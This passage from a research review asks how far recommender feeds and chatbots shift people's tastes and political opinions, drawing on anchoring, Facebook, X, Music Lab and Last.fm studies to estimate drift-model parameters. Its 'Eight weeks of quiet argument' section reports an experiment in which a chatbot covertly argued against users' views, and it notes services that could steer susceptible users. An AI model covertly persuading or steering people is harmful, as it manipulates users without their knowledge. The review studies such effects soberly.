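| Sitcom, prediction before the episode | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, prediction after the episode | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, prediction before, from a system "in its early stages" | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Shows picked by a real recommender | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Seeing a predicted rating after watching an episode shifted people's own ratings about as much as seeing it beforehand, even though a prediction seen afterward can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number probably acts as an *anchor*, a starting value that pulls people's answers toward it as they decide what rating to give. But people don't follow every number they see. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the remaining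 difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), describes the prediction as an anchor for a preference that the viewer constructs when asked. If so, she may have had no settled opinion of the sitcom for the prediction to distort. These experiments measured ratings only once, so they can't show whether her new opinion lasts. To test that, a researcher would have to ask her again later without showing the prediction.

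The effect extends beyond rating scales. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for digital songs. A university summary, the Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), reports that people would pay 10–15% more for each extra star. People presumably think harder about a price than about a rating, but they can still anchor the price on the stars they have just seen.

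The 0.35 figure belongs in the equation that turns a user's state into the behaviour the service observes, and should not be used as γ in a drift model. These experiments measured how far a person's rating of one item moved toward a number, but did not test whether she then liked similar items more. If a prediction is one point too high and the user's rating moves 0.35 points toward it, the service records an error of 0.65 points and seems more accurate than it is. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) still lists this pull and the inconsistency of people's answers among the reasons to treat ratings as unreliable evidence of taste. Adomavicius and colleagues left open how far a system could pull people if it kept showing them biased predictions.

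### What people read and what they think

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports the two-month Facebook experiment that reviewers compare with Bail and colleagues' Twitter study. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements and randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, up to four conservative ones, or nothing. About half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Nobody paid them to read anything, and Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

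The offers considerably changed what participants read. Levy tracked the browsing of 1,835 participants for at least two weeks. Being given the liberal rather than the conservative offer shifted the average slant of the news sites people visited by 14% of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives.

Their feelings changed much less. In a second survey of 17,635 people two months later, those offered outlets from the other side were 0.03 standard deviations less hostile to the opposing party than those offered outlets from their own side. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, the difference was 0.06. On a 0-to-100 scale, the offer narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by 0.58 points. In the United States, that gap grew by somewhere between 3.8 and 10.5 points from 1996 to 2016.

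Levy found no effect on political opinions, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large one. This may be partly because people saw few of the posts. Facebook showed subscribers substantially fewer posts from outlets on the opposing political side than from outlets on their own.

Researchers working with Facebook's owner, Meta, made larger changes to people's feeds around the 2020 presidential election. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no detectable change in eight measures of political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, instead of a ranked feed, for three months. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their attitudes didn't change detectably either. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization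 in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) likewise write that the 2020 experiments had strong effects on what people saw and clicked, but limited short-run effects on attitudes.

In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos. The researchers controlled whether the recommendations were balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views. The exposure was brief, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of watching every evening for a year.

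Two experiments on X found larger changes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the opposing party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign. Within ten days, users' feelings toward that party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers selected posts for their hostility, whereas most update rules depend only on an item's position.

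Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 American X users to the ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved toward conservative positions on several current issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but those who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed.

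Under the drift rule, a user's preferences move back as easily as they shifted once the items change back. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the feed had changed whom people followed, so the items didn't fully change back. A simulator could reproduce this by including followed accounts in the user state, without making opinions any harder to reverse. This may also be why the 2020 experiments found so little. Their participants had already been using Facebook and Instagram, and three months without the ranking may not have reversed its earlier effects.

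### More extreme reading, same readers

What people read can also become more extreme while their opinions stay the same. D'Ignazi and colleagues built a model of a news site on which people click on articles close to their own views, prefer articles near the top of the list, and are more likely to like or share articles if their views are extreme. To estimate these tendencies, the researchers gave 432 people randomly ordered lists of ten articles, each list about one event. Participants first placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right, then picked one article and said whether they would like or share it. They did this once for each of four topics.

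In the model, a click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η points. With full personalisation, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers have separate rankings, each based only on that group's clicks, likes and shares. Suppose η is 100, the highest value in the simulations, and strongly left-wing readers like or share 40% of the articles they open, compared with 20% for mildly left-wing readers. A click from a strongly left-wing reader is worth 41 points on average, compared with 21 for a click from a mildly left-wing reader. So articles that suit the strongly left-wing readers rise to the top of the left-wing list, where the milder readers click on them too.

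D'Ignazi and colleagues then gave new participants article rankings that changed as people clicked. They ran 24 rankings, 12 with neither personalisation nor a bonus for likes and shares, and 12 with both at full strength. They conclude that the combination leads people to choose more extreme articles and pushes the two camps' choices further apart.

No user's opinion changes in this model, so γ is zero. A company that looked only at its click records might still conclude that its users were becoming radical. A feedback loop in the service is enough to change what people consume, as in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation of shopping and listening.

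Real services reward active engagement. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the ranking code X published in 2023, which gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5. The paper also cites an audit in which X's ranking amplified divisive posts that users said they didn't want.

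D'Ignazi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people with extreme views like and share more. This seems to support one of the assumptions that make steering worthwhile, but the evidence compares different people. Like a company's viewing records, it can't show whether the same person would engage more after becoming more extreme.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Simulated users' preferences often change slightly with each item, and these changes add up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came close to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. The second used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly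 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

If everyone started on the side the chatbot argued against, moving the whole group to the other side would be a shift of 100 points. On that assumption, the open conversation covered about 21% of the distance, which gives a step size γ of 0.21 for one conversation. If the policy came up once a week for everyone in the covert group, eight exposures covered 1% of the distance, so γ is about 0.0013. With γ at 0.1, eight exposures would have covered 57%.

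The estimate depends heavily on how often the topic came up. If it came up once for each person, γ is 0.01. If it came up once for one person in ten and never for the rest, the people who read an argument moved by 10 points on average, and γ is 0.1. The result is good evidence that a chatbot has little effect over eight weeks if it argues only when the topic comes up, but weaker evidence about how much each argument moves the person who reads it.

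The experiment also doesn't establish whether small effects accumulate, because that depends on how quickly they fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports one of the few measurements of how long effects last. In its British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 10 points out of 100. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

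Suppose that 40% of any shift remains after a month, and that the fading continues at the same rate. People then move about 19% of the way back to their original opinion each week, as they would in a model that gives the innate opinion a weight of 0.19 per week. Weekly exposures could add up to at most about five times the effect of one. If the covert chatbot had shifted opinions by 1 point after eight weekly arguments, further weekly arguments would never bring the total shift above about 1.2 points. With no fading, it would reach 6.3 points after a year.

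A single follow-up can't show which of these is closer to the truth. The effect might instead fall quickly to 40% and stay there, in which case every argument would have a lasting effect and these effects could keep adding up. Some of the initial shift may also have been politeness toward a persuasive partner, which would disappear by the next survey without anyone's opinion changing back.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), a review of this research, the commentator Tadepalli writes that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in studies but have had no visible effect of that size outside them. Velez and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Similarly, a recommender's users can scroll past whatever they don't want to watch. But a recommender doesn't have to wait for a topic to come up, and it can fill a whole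 evening with one subject.

### From measured shifts to step sizes

Levy's experiment allows another rough estimate. Under the drift rule, a reader's opinion settles at the average position of what she reads. So if the two offers pushed people's reading apart by 14% of the gap between what liberals and conservatives read, their opinions should eventually have moved apart by 14% of the gap between liberal and conservative opinions.

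The estimate needs five assumptions:

- People's opinions matched their reading before the experiment.
- Liberals and conservatives differ by one standard deviation in their opinions, which is probably too low.
- The change in reading lasted the full two months.
- Each person read 100 news articles in that time, and nothing else affected her politics.
- The survey would have picked up a difference of 0.03 standard deviations in opinions, as it did for hostility.

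The rule then predicts an eventual difference of 0.14 standard deviations. γ must be less than about 0.0024 per article for the actual difference to have stayed below 0.03. If γ were 0.1, the difference would have reached 90% of the predicted 0.14 after 22 articles.

| Source of the step size | One step | γ | Steps to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curmei and colleagues' simulations | One item | 0.1 | 7 |
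| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | One conversation | 0.21 | 3 |
| Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion | One argument a week | 0.0013 | About 550 |
| Levy, news on Facebook | One article | Below 0.0024 | At least 290 |
| Sanna Passino and colleagues, listening on Spotify | One track, at 500 a quarter | 0.0009 | About 780 |

The Spotify figure comes from listening records rather than an experiment, but a γ of 0.1 per item still looks far too large for an ordinary feed. It is closer to the effect of a conversation in which someone tries to change another person's mind.

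A smaller step size makes steering much less worthwhile. By the earlier break-even formula, a service that gives up a fifth of its usual reward during a six-step move, and values each step at 99% of the one before, needs only about 1% more than its usual reward afterwards to break even. If the move takes 290 steps, it needs about 4.5 times its usual reward. A more patient service, which values each step at 99.9% of the one before, needs only 7% more than its usual reward after a 290-step move.

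A modeller can't replace 0.1 with 0.002 and keep everything else, because most simulated users are influenced only by the recommender. Real people also hear from family, colleagues and television. If the news sites in Levy's experiment made up only a fifth of what shaped a reader's politics, the drift rule would predict an eventual difference of 0.028 standard deviations even with γ at 0.1, which the survey could easily have missed. A person who responds strongly to everything she hears and a person who responds weakly to a single feed can look the same in a field experiment, but they would behave differently if the feed became most of what they heard.

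### What an average leaves out

A shift of 21 points on a yes-or-no question means that a net 21 people in 100 changed sides. A simulation that gives everyone a γ of 0.21 instead moves every user part of the way towards the persuader's position. If all the users start at 0.2 and the persuader argues for 1, one conversation brings each of them to 0.37, and nobody crosses the midpoint. To match the experiment, a modeller would have to let users differ, or let each one move a long way with a small probability.

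The joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues shows signs of such differences. The correlation between the change in the displayed prediction and the change in a person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals. Each person rated only a few dozen jokes, so some of that spread must be chance. Still, a company that knew which users were at the upper end could concentrate on them, and an average effect close to zero would be little reassurance to those users.

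Field experiments usually treat scattered individuals but not their friends. In *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, Keijzer and Mäs (2022) argue that it is therefore risky to infer effects on a society from effects on individuals, because people who change also influence others. They criticise both those who blame personalisation for polarisation and those who dismiss that claim because the measured effects are weak.

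The difference can be large under DeGroot's averaging rule. Suppose a user gives a weight of 0.02 to the recommended item, 0.18 to her friends' opinions and 0.8 to her own. If the experimenters change only her feed, her friends' opinions stay fixed, so she settles only 10% of the way to the item. If the service shows the item to everyone, her friends' opinions move with hers. The whole group gets halfway to the item in about 35 rounds and eventually reaches it, although each person still gives the item a weight of only 0.02.

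## Can a model of political opinion describe a taste in music or film?

The calculation about friends assumes that people pull their friends' tastes toward their own, as the averaging rules assume for opinions. Lankireddy and colleagues write that research on opinion dynamics can be extended to the effect of recommendations on preferences. A modeller can do this by keeping the equations and changing only what the symbols stand for. Dean and Morgenstern, for example, took a rule about political campaigns and let each dimension stand for a genre or theme.

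| In a model of opinion | In a model of taste |
|---|---|
| A person who states an opinion | An item with a position |
| Agreement between two people | Affinity between user and item, which the service observes as a rating or watch time |
| A scale for an issue, from against to for | A scale for a genre or theme |
| A conversation | A recommendation |

### A film is not an opinion

Experts can use each other's estimates as evidence about the right answer, but an action film gives a viewer no evidence that she should like action films more. A friend's praise for a film is more like an expert's estimate, because it is evidence about a film she hasn't seen. But it concerns only that film, and she can check it by watching the film herself.

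People who disagree about a tax may have to argue, because they will all live under the same one, but two friends can like different music for decades without coming to agree.

Two people who agree about a tax today can still agree about it tomorrow, but a viewer who has just watched the film that suits her best probably won't want to watch it again the next evening. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom creates a negative feedback loop, but under their rule, each showing of a film she likes makes her like it more. If she gets bored, the rule gets both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

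### What is the opposite of jazz?

No kind of music is the opposite of jazz in the way that opposing a tax is the opposite of supporting it. A modeller can give a listener a negative score for jazz to represent dislike, and *Cultural resources and cultural distinction in networks* gives some support for recording dislikes, or at least avoidance. It found that shared non-consumption of musical genres mattered as much to relationships as shared consumption, although musical tastes were linked only to strong relationships. But it makes little sense to treat −1 on the jazz scale as a position toward which people can converge, because two people who avoid jazz may have no other musical taste in common, while two opponents of a tax hold the same position on it.

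A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it could describe someone who has heard a lot of jazz and is indifferent to it or someone who has never heard any. A single record might change the second person's taste much more than the first's. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that users in their models have preferences even for content they haven't seen, so those preferences can change but never form for the first time.

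People can also like many genres at once. Someone torn between tax rates of 10% and 30% might settle for 20%. But a listener might love both baroque music, at 0 on some scale, and heavy metal, at 1. A model that averages her listening puts her at 0.5 and recommends something halfway between, which she may not like.

Using a separate number for each genre avoids this problem only if the numbers can change independently. Suppose someone listens only to rock, for two hours a day, and then adds an hour of jazz. Rock's share of her listening falls from 100% to 67%. A model based on shares would represent this as a move a third of the way from rock to jazz, even though she still plays as much rock as before and may like it just as much.

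### Do hits change people's tastes?

The best-known experiments on social influence in music used a website called Music Lab. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

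In all eight worlds, where people saw download counts, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people who saw no counts. A song's success also varied from one world to another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers showed the songs' popularity in reverse order. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

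The counts had a large effect on what people tried. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. When the site listed songs in order of popularity, these chances were almost 50% and about 5%. The layout explains part of this larger gap, since people click more on songs near the top of a list even when the order is random.

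People may try a song only out of curiosity. In the experiment with the ordered list, participants downloaded about 40% of the songs they listened to. In a later experiment, 2,930 mostly older participants downloaded 17%. A service that counted every play as evidence of taste would often be wrong.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, conclude that the download counts affected only which songs people tried, not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. They base this partly on the finding that, among people who saw no counts, the songs with the most appealing titles weren't especially likely to be downloaded once heard. That is weak evidence about whether a high count makes a song sound better.

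Their simulation is better evidence. It gives each song a fixed chance that a listener will download it, regardless of its download count. For the ordered list, the simulation produced an inequality score of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 in the experiment, and it matched the experiment's unpredictability almost as closely. The counts could therefore have produced the hits without changing anyone's opinion of a song.

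The experiments don't rule out a small effect on people's judgment. In the later experiment, participants who saw counts downloaded 19.3% of the songs they heard and gave an average of 2.70 stars out of 5. Those who saw no counts downloaded 14.3% and gave 2.55 stars. The counts may have led people to better songs or made the same songs seem better, but we can't tell which from these averages. Each person took part only once, so the experiments don't show whether anyone's taste changed afterwards. In a simulator, most of the effect of a download count belongs in the choice model, which turns tastes into clicks, and little or none of it in the update rule.

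### Do friends pass on their tastes?

Friends often like the same music, either because they influence each other's tastes or because they became friends through a shared taste. Kevin Lewis, Marco Gonzalez and Jason Kaufman tried to separate the two explanations using Facebook profiles from an American college. According to Harvard Gazette's *Taste test* (2012), they recorded students' friends and favourite music, films and books once a year for four years. They grouped the favourites into broad clusters and used a statistical model to estimate the most likely changes in friendships and tastes between one year's profiles and the next.

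Students who shared certain tastes in music, such as classical and jazz or light and classic rock, were more likely to become friends. The same was true of some tastes in films, but not of tastes in books. Only the taste for classical music and jazz spread from friend to friend.

This is evidence against simulators in which every user's taste moves toward the average of her friends' tastes. But the profiles listed what students said they liked, and the clusters were broad. If a student introduced a friend to a new rock band, and the friend already listed similar bands, the study would have recorded no change.

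Listening records show friends influencing each other in the short term. In *Social Complex Contagion in Music Listenership*, Ternovski and Yasseri (2017) studied about 1.3 million users of Last.fm, a site that tracks what people play. The users were concertgoers and their friends on the site. Right after a concert, attendees played the artist about one more time a day. For well-established artists, friends who hadn't gone played the artist 0.06 more times a day, an increase of about 15%. For rising artists, the researchers found no clear effect on friends.

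The analysis of friends included only people who played the artist at least once in the two months around the concert, and it measured the jump within a day or two of the concert. Many of these friends may already have liked the artist and needed only a reminder.

A sudden rise in an artist's popularity could instead drive existing fans away. According to identity-signalling theory, people use their tastes to show who they are, and abandon a taste when too many others adopt it. This would be repulsion from the other fans, not from the music. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Before They Were Cool*, looked for this effect in the Last.fm histories of 594,415 users. They found 78 sudden rises in popularity, in which the number of people discovering an artist tripled in a month without a new release, for example because a film had used a song.

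Early fans moved toward the crowd. Over the next six months, 25.8% of those who were still listening stopped playing the artist, compared with 29.1% of early fans of similar artists. Among fans who had already drifted away, 29.6% came back, compared with 25.0% in the comparison group. For those who kept listening, the newcomers' favourite song started at 8.4% of their plays of the artist, and that share rose by 3 percentage points relative to the comparison fans.

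Chen and colleagues attribute this to renewed attention, since a film that brings an artist new listeners also reminds existing fans of the artist. If they are right, an averaging rule would correctly predict the direction of the change, but for the wrong reason. It would also imply that the fans' taste had changed, although their total listening to the artist stayed about the same.

Political views may not spread between friends in the way the models assume either. Wang, Lizardo and Hachen (2020), in *Neither influence nor selection*, followed two groups of University of Notre Dame students (196 and 483 people) through their first two years. They used phone records to see who contacted whom, and surveys to track where students placed themselves between liberal and conservative. Most students' positions changed little. The researchers found no sign that students moved toward their friends'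 positions or chose friends who shared their own, though they cite an earlier study that did find influence. The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple contrast between opinions that spread and tastes that don't.

### How stable are musical tastes?

How stable a taste looks depends on whether researchers track artists or broader styles. At the rates Chen and colleagues found for the comparison artists, about 29% of active fans stop listening in half a year and 25% of lapsed fans return. If those rates stayed constant, about 46% of the fans would be listening in any given half-year, and individual fans might leave and come back several times. A simulator that treated every departure as a lasting change in taste would greatly overstate how much people change.

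Over longer periods, listening becomes more settled. *Soundtracks of Our Lives* (Golubovikj et al., 2025) found that young people listened to a broad range of contemporary music, while older people's listening was narrower and more personal. The data cover 15 years and more than 40,000 Last.fm users, according to the University of Primorska, where two of the researchers work. Co-author Alan Said says in a statement quoted by Nautilus that adults have usually found a style they identify with.

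This suggests that the step size γ should fall with age. In one version of Dean and Morgenstern's model, people become less sensitive over time, but their sensitivity depends on how many recommendations the service has made, so a new user aged 60 would be as easy to influence as a new teenage user.

Measures of stability can also miss large changes. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) uses data from the streaming service Deezer to measure how evenly the tracks a listener knows are spread across clusters of music, and how this diversity changes over time. If 70% of a listener's known tracks are jazz and 30% are rock, her diversity score is 0.61. If her known tracks later become 70% metal and 30% rock, the score is still 0.61, although jazz has disappeared. Researchers need to follow the genres themselves to see such a change. Marey and colleagues have released suitable data, covering 17 months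 of genre-tagged listening by 2,000 Deezer users.

### Why reuse opinion models at all?

Using the same equations as an opinion model saves modellers a great deal of work, because researchers have already proved when averaging leads to agreement and when repulsion splits a population. Adding boredom, several simultaneous tastes and a difference between seeing and watching would make a model more realistic, but probably too complicated for most of those proofs. A simple model can also show that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions, even if nobody has measured its parameters.

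News articles and political videos often express opinions. Readers can agree or disagree with an article and argue about it with friends, so the substitutions in the first table change much less. But a click may still show curiosity or anger instead of agreement.

Political ideology and cultural preferences were consistently correlated in 28 years of American survey data, according to The Society Pages' summary of *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (2015), by Daniel DellaPosta, Yongren Shi and Michael Macy. A service might therefore be able to guess a user's politics from her taste in music. But the correlation doesn't show that changing her taste would change her politics, or that the two change by the same rule.

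The proofs hold only for the equations, which may not fit every kind of preference. A theorem that a population splits into two opposite camps may describe voters, but it can't describe music listeners if it requires a genre such as jazz to have an opposite. The drift rule is easier to defend for films and music because it doesn't need opposites and its main support comes from experiments on liking rather than political opinion.

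### A test for each parameter

A modeller can test a borrowed rule by asking what data they would need to estimate each of its parameters. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* models Music Lab with three quantities that researchers can estimate from records of plays and downloads. A song's "appeal" is people's tendency to try it based on its name and band, its "quality" is the chance that someone who tries it will download it, and a position's "visibility" is the chance that people will try whatever song is there.

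The model also needs a number that sets how much a song's appeal counts relative to its download count. Krumme and colleagues found that 900 fitted best when the songs were in a grid and 200 when they were in an ordered list. The number therefore seems to depend on the page layout as well as the listeners, so it may be different on another site.

For the update rules, the corresponding observations would be roughly these:

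| Parameter | What a researcher could observe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Position of an item | Descriptions by people outside the experiment | If the service infers positions from clicks, a change in users can look like a change in items |
| User state | Choices from a random selection of unfamiliar items | Everyday clicks also depend on what the service shows |
| Step size γ | The change in those choices after randomly assigned films of one kind | Temporary boredom could hide a lasting change |
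| Innate opinion | The taste to which she returns after the recommendations stop | Friends could also pull her back |
| Weight on friends | The change in her choices when experimenters alter only her friends' recommendations | Friends may remind her of things she already likes |
| Confidence bound | The greatest distance at which a film she has watched still changes her later choices | Skipping a distant film shows what she chooses, not how films affect her |
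| Strength of repulsion | A drop in her choices of similar films after one she disliked, compared with people who didn't see it | She may avoid those films without moving toward anything else |

Most opinion models have no parameter for boredom, so it isn't in the table, but a service could easily measure it. The service could show some viewers several similar films in a row and record how long they wait before choosing another of the same kind. If they return to such films after a week, their taste probably hasn't changed, but a simulator with no boredom parameter would represent the break as a change of taste.
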